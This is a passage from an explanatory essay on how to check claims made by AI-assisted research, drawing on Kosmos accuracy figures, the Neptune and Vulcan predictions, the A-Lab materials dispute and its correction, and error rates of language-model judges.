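| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
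| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The developers did this evaluation themselves and chose the three reports as representative. With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy rate for interpretations could be from about 36% to 77%. Reports are usually worth reading for their interpretations, which depend on the other statements being right. If a conclusion needs three statements from data analysis, one from the literature and one interpretation, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 30% of the time.

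An interpretation may also be one that nobody can confirm or refute yet, and the two labels left no room for that.

Scientists agree even less on how to test whether a finding is new or important. Kosmos's collaborators rated the valuable findings from its longest runs as moderately to completely novel, which is an informed opinion but not a test others could repeat. A literature search can refute a claim of novelty by finding an earlier report, but it can't prove the claim, because an earlier report may use different words or be missing from the database. The searcher also has to decide how similar two findings must be to count as the same. A checker can test only a narrower claim, such as "no paper in this database before 1 October reports a link between these two proteins."

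Importance depends partly on what other people later do with a result, so a score on the day of publication is a forecast.

It is hard to specify a check for an explanation because rival explanations can make the same predictions. In the sixteenth century, Copernicus proposed that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Tycho Brahe proposed that the Sun circles the Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. Given the same orbits, both arrangements put every planet in the same direction as seen from the Earth, so a checker that compared predicted directions with observed ones would have passed both.

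### Neptune and Vulcan

Sometimes a claim is clear enough to test, but the evidence arrives much later. In the 1840s, Uranus was drifting away from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in September 1846 he sent his prediction to the Berlin Observatory. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position on the night the letter arrived.

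The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was also moving round faster than Newton's laws predicted, by an amount now put at 43 arcseconds per century. In 1859, Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit were responsible. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Two astronomers also thought they saw it during the solar eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm these sightings. In 1915, Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

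A checker in 1860 could have tested whether adding an unseen mass brought the calculated orbits of Uranus and Mercury into line with the observations. Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan would both have passed. He used the same reasoning for each, but telescopes confirmed Neptune almost at once, while astronomers waited 56 years for a satisfactory alternative to Vulcan. Even for Neptune, passing the check would not have shown that the predicted orbit was correct. Le Verrier put the planet at an average of 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true figure is 30.

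A checker for claims like these needs a third verdict, "undecided", with a date and the observation that would settle the question. For Vulcan, astronomers could have listed the next eclipses and the size of object each should reveal. Repeated failures to find the planet would then have counted against the claim long before anyone had a better explanation.

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to make inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run in which the lab tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. According to Chemistry World (2024), the original version of the paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

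The lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so each substance has a characteristic pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models proposed which substances were in the powder. Automated Rietveld refinement, a standard method, then adjusted a model of those crystals until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible. If the target appeared to make up more than half the powder by weight, the lab stopped looking for a better recipe.

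In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the materials was new. They examined the 36 samples the A-Lab team had classed as full successes and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits so badly that it proves nothing | 18 |
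| The fit uses a different crystal structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already in the database | 3 |

The most common problem is that the database behind the predictions can list a known disordered material as an unfamiliar ordered one. In an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own positions. In a disordered one, they are spread randomly over the same positions. The database contains only ordered structures because the calculations can't represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel.

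For example, the critics disputed the team's Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, a sample the team had reground and reheated by hand. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern had none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also suggested a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. A random mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide should therefore measure about 4.203, which is the value in the A-Lab's own file. The sample was probably an ordinary mixture of two oxides that chemists have studied for many years.

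In other cases, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the material was ordered or disordered. One target contained tin and antimony, which have 50 and 51 electrons per atom. X-rays scatter off electrons, so the ordered and disordered versions give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues point out that the known version belongs to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

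Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted further data that he said confirmed the compounds, and he accepted that a person could do a better refinement. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a chemist not involved in the dispute, thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal but said that a knowledgeable person still had to determine what the lab had made.

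Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published *Author Correction* in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. They wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 and left four inconclusive, so the corrected count is 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%.

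These aren't the same 36 samples that the critics counted. The critics left out seven low-purity samples and included two that needed human help.

The two sides used different specifications, so the correction doesn't refute the critics' main conclusion. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or partially disordered version of the target. If chemists already knew the disordered version, a powder can meet that criterion without being a new material by the critics' standard. The two sides also disagree about some of the evidence. Szymanski and colleagues say that the patterns of all 36 confirmed samples fit satisfactorily only if the target is present. Leeman and colleagues found that known compounds explained many of the patterns better, although they had to recover the data from published graphs and don't claim that their fits are definitive.

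Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends stating each claim the evidence supports alongside the stronger claim it doesn't support. For the A-Lab, this means testing four claims separately.

| Claim | Suitable test | Position after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The powder contains the target, ordered or partially disordered | compare fits with and without the target, allowing for every known compound that could have formed | the A-Lab team confirms 36 of 40; the critics had disputed many of the fits |
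| The target makes up most of the powder | weight fractions from a good fit | many samples contain prominent by-products |
| The atoms are ordered as predicted | extra peaks, or another technique if X-rays can't distinguish the versions | the critics found no evidence in 24 of 36 samples |
| The material is new to science | search for ordered and disordered versions in databases and papers | the A-Lab team doesn't claim this |

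Fixed code could have done much of this work in 2023. It could have rejected any fit that left a strong peak unexplained or did not improve on the known compounds that the same ingredients can form. Someone who knows chemistry would have had to write those rules. Such checks still matter because the A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports.

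### Running every defensible version

If a method leaves choices open, the checker can run all the reasonable combinations and report every result. The twelve versions of the galaxy analysis support the claim that the population extends between 2 and 4 kpc, but not the specific figure of 2.7 kpc. Comparing versions that differ in only one choice also shows how much that choice affects the result, and therefore where more work would help.

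Someone who knows the field has to decide which versions are defensible, preferably before seeing any results. Six of the twelve versions left out the distance correction. An astronomer who considered the correction necessary would drop those six, and the range might shrink. A critic could instead add weak versions until a sound result looked fragile.

The share of versions that agree isn't a probability either. If nine of the twelve had supported a claim, that wouldn't make it 75% likely, because the versions share most of their data and code. The number of versions also grows quickly. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions, so if the analysis is slow, there may only be time to run a random sample.

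For the drug table, reporting both versions means reporting a 10-point benefit and a 10-point harm. Averaging them to zero would be wrong, because neither explanation implies that the drug has no effect.

### Agreeing on the test with critics

In the A-Lab dispute, the two sides argued about the definition of success after seeing the data. Before the robots started, they could have agreed on which databases to search, whether a disordered version counts, how pure the sample must be, and what to do when two crystals give the same pattern. They would then have agreed on the number of successes, though they might still have disagreed about whether a success was important.

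In consciousness research, supporters of two rival theories agreed on predictions before a set of brain-imaging experiments published in 2025. The results went against some of each theory's predictions. Neither side had to give up its theory, but both had to explain specific failures that they had agreed in advance would be relevant.

The method works only if the critics are willing to take part and know enough to find the weak points. It also takes time, so it suits a few major claims better than many small ones.

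### Panels and language-model judges

When a question needs judgement, several experts can answer it separately, without knowing whether a person or an AI system produced the claim. Their raw agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two experts each call 80% of findings novel. If they chose those findings at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Actual agreement of 75% is therefore only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In that case, the definition of "novel" needs more work before anyone relies on the ratings.

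Experts can't read everything that AI systems produce, so a builder may want a language model to judge the rest. Its error rates have to come from claims that experts have already labelled. Suppose a judge passes 90 of 100 correct statements and 20 of 100 wrong ones. It then passes 620 of 1,000 new statements. If *p* is the share of new statements that are correct,

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.62

so *p* is 0.6. About 600 statements are correct, of which the judge passes 540, and it also passes 80 of the 400 wrong ones. About 13% of the accepted statements are therefore wrong.

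This estimate applies to the batch as a whole and can't identify which 80 statements are wrong. It is also uncertain, because the 20% error rate was measured on only 100 wrong statements. The true rate could be from about 13% to 29%, which would put *p* between roughly 64% and 54%. As with any checker, the measured rates hold only for statements like the labelled ones, so experts should keep labelling a random sample of new statements.

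One accuracy figure for all kinds of statement isn't enough, because a judge that does well on Kosmos's data-analysis statements could do badly on its interpretations.

### Will science drift towards what code can score?

One worry is that automatic checks will change which questions scientists ask. AI systems improve fastest where they get quick feedback, and funders may prefer results that have passed a check. Researchers could then spend more time on questions whose answers can be scored and less on the kind of interpretation that Kosmos often got wrong.

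The cases above contain small examples of this. The A-Lab's targets were all ordered crystals because its source database couldn't represent disordered ones, even though disorder is common in real materials. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether AI can make discoveries, but a new discovery may take decades to confirm, so they tested whether it could reproduce known results. That was sensible, but doing well on that test wouldn't show that a system can discover anything.

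Partial checks can still remove many errors. The scientists refuted 21 of the 102 Kosmos statements, and 13 of those came from data analysis or the literature, where a second analysis or a look at the cited paper has a good chance of exposing a mistake. Catching and removing all 13 would have raised the share of correct statements from 79% to 91%, but checks might miss some because rerunning a flawed analysis repeats the flaw. For the A-Lab, a rule against bad fits might have excluded up to half of the 36 samples that the critics examined, without anyone having to define "new".

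Removing those errors would also leave experts more time for claims that code can't check. But experts can review those claims only if they stay in the report, clearly marked as unchecked. Publishing only what had passed an automatic check would have removed all 19 of Kosmos's interpretations, including the 11 that the scientists supported.
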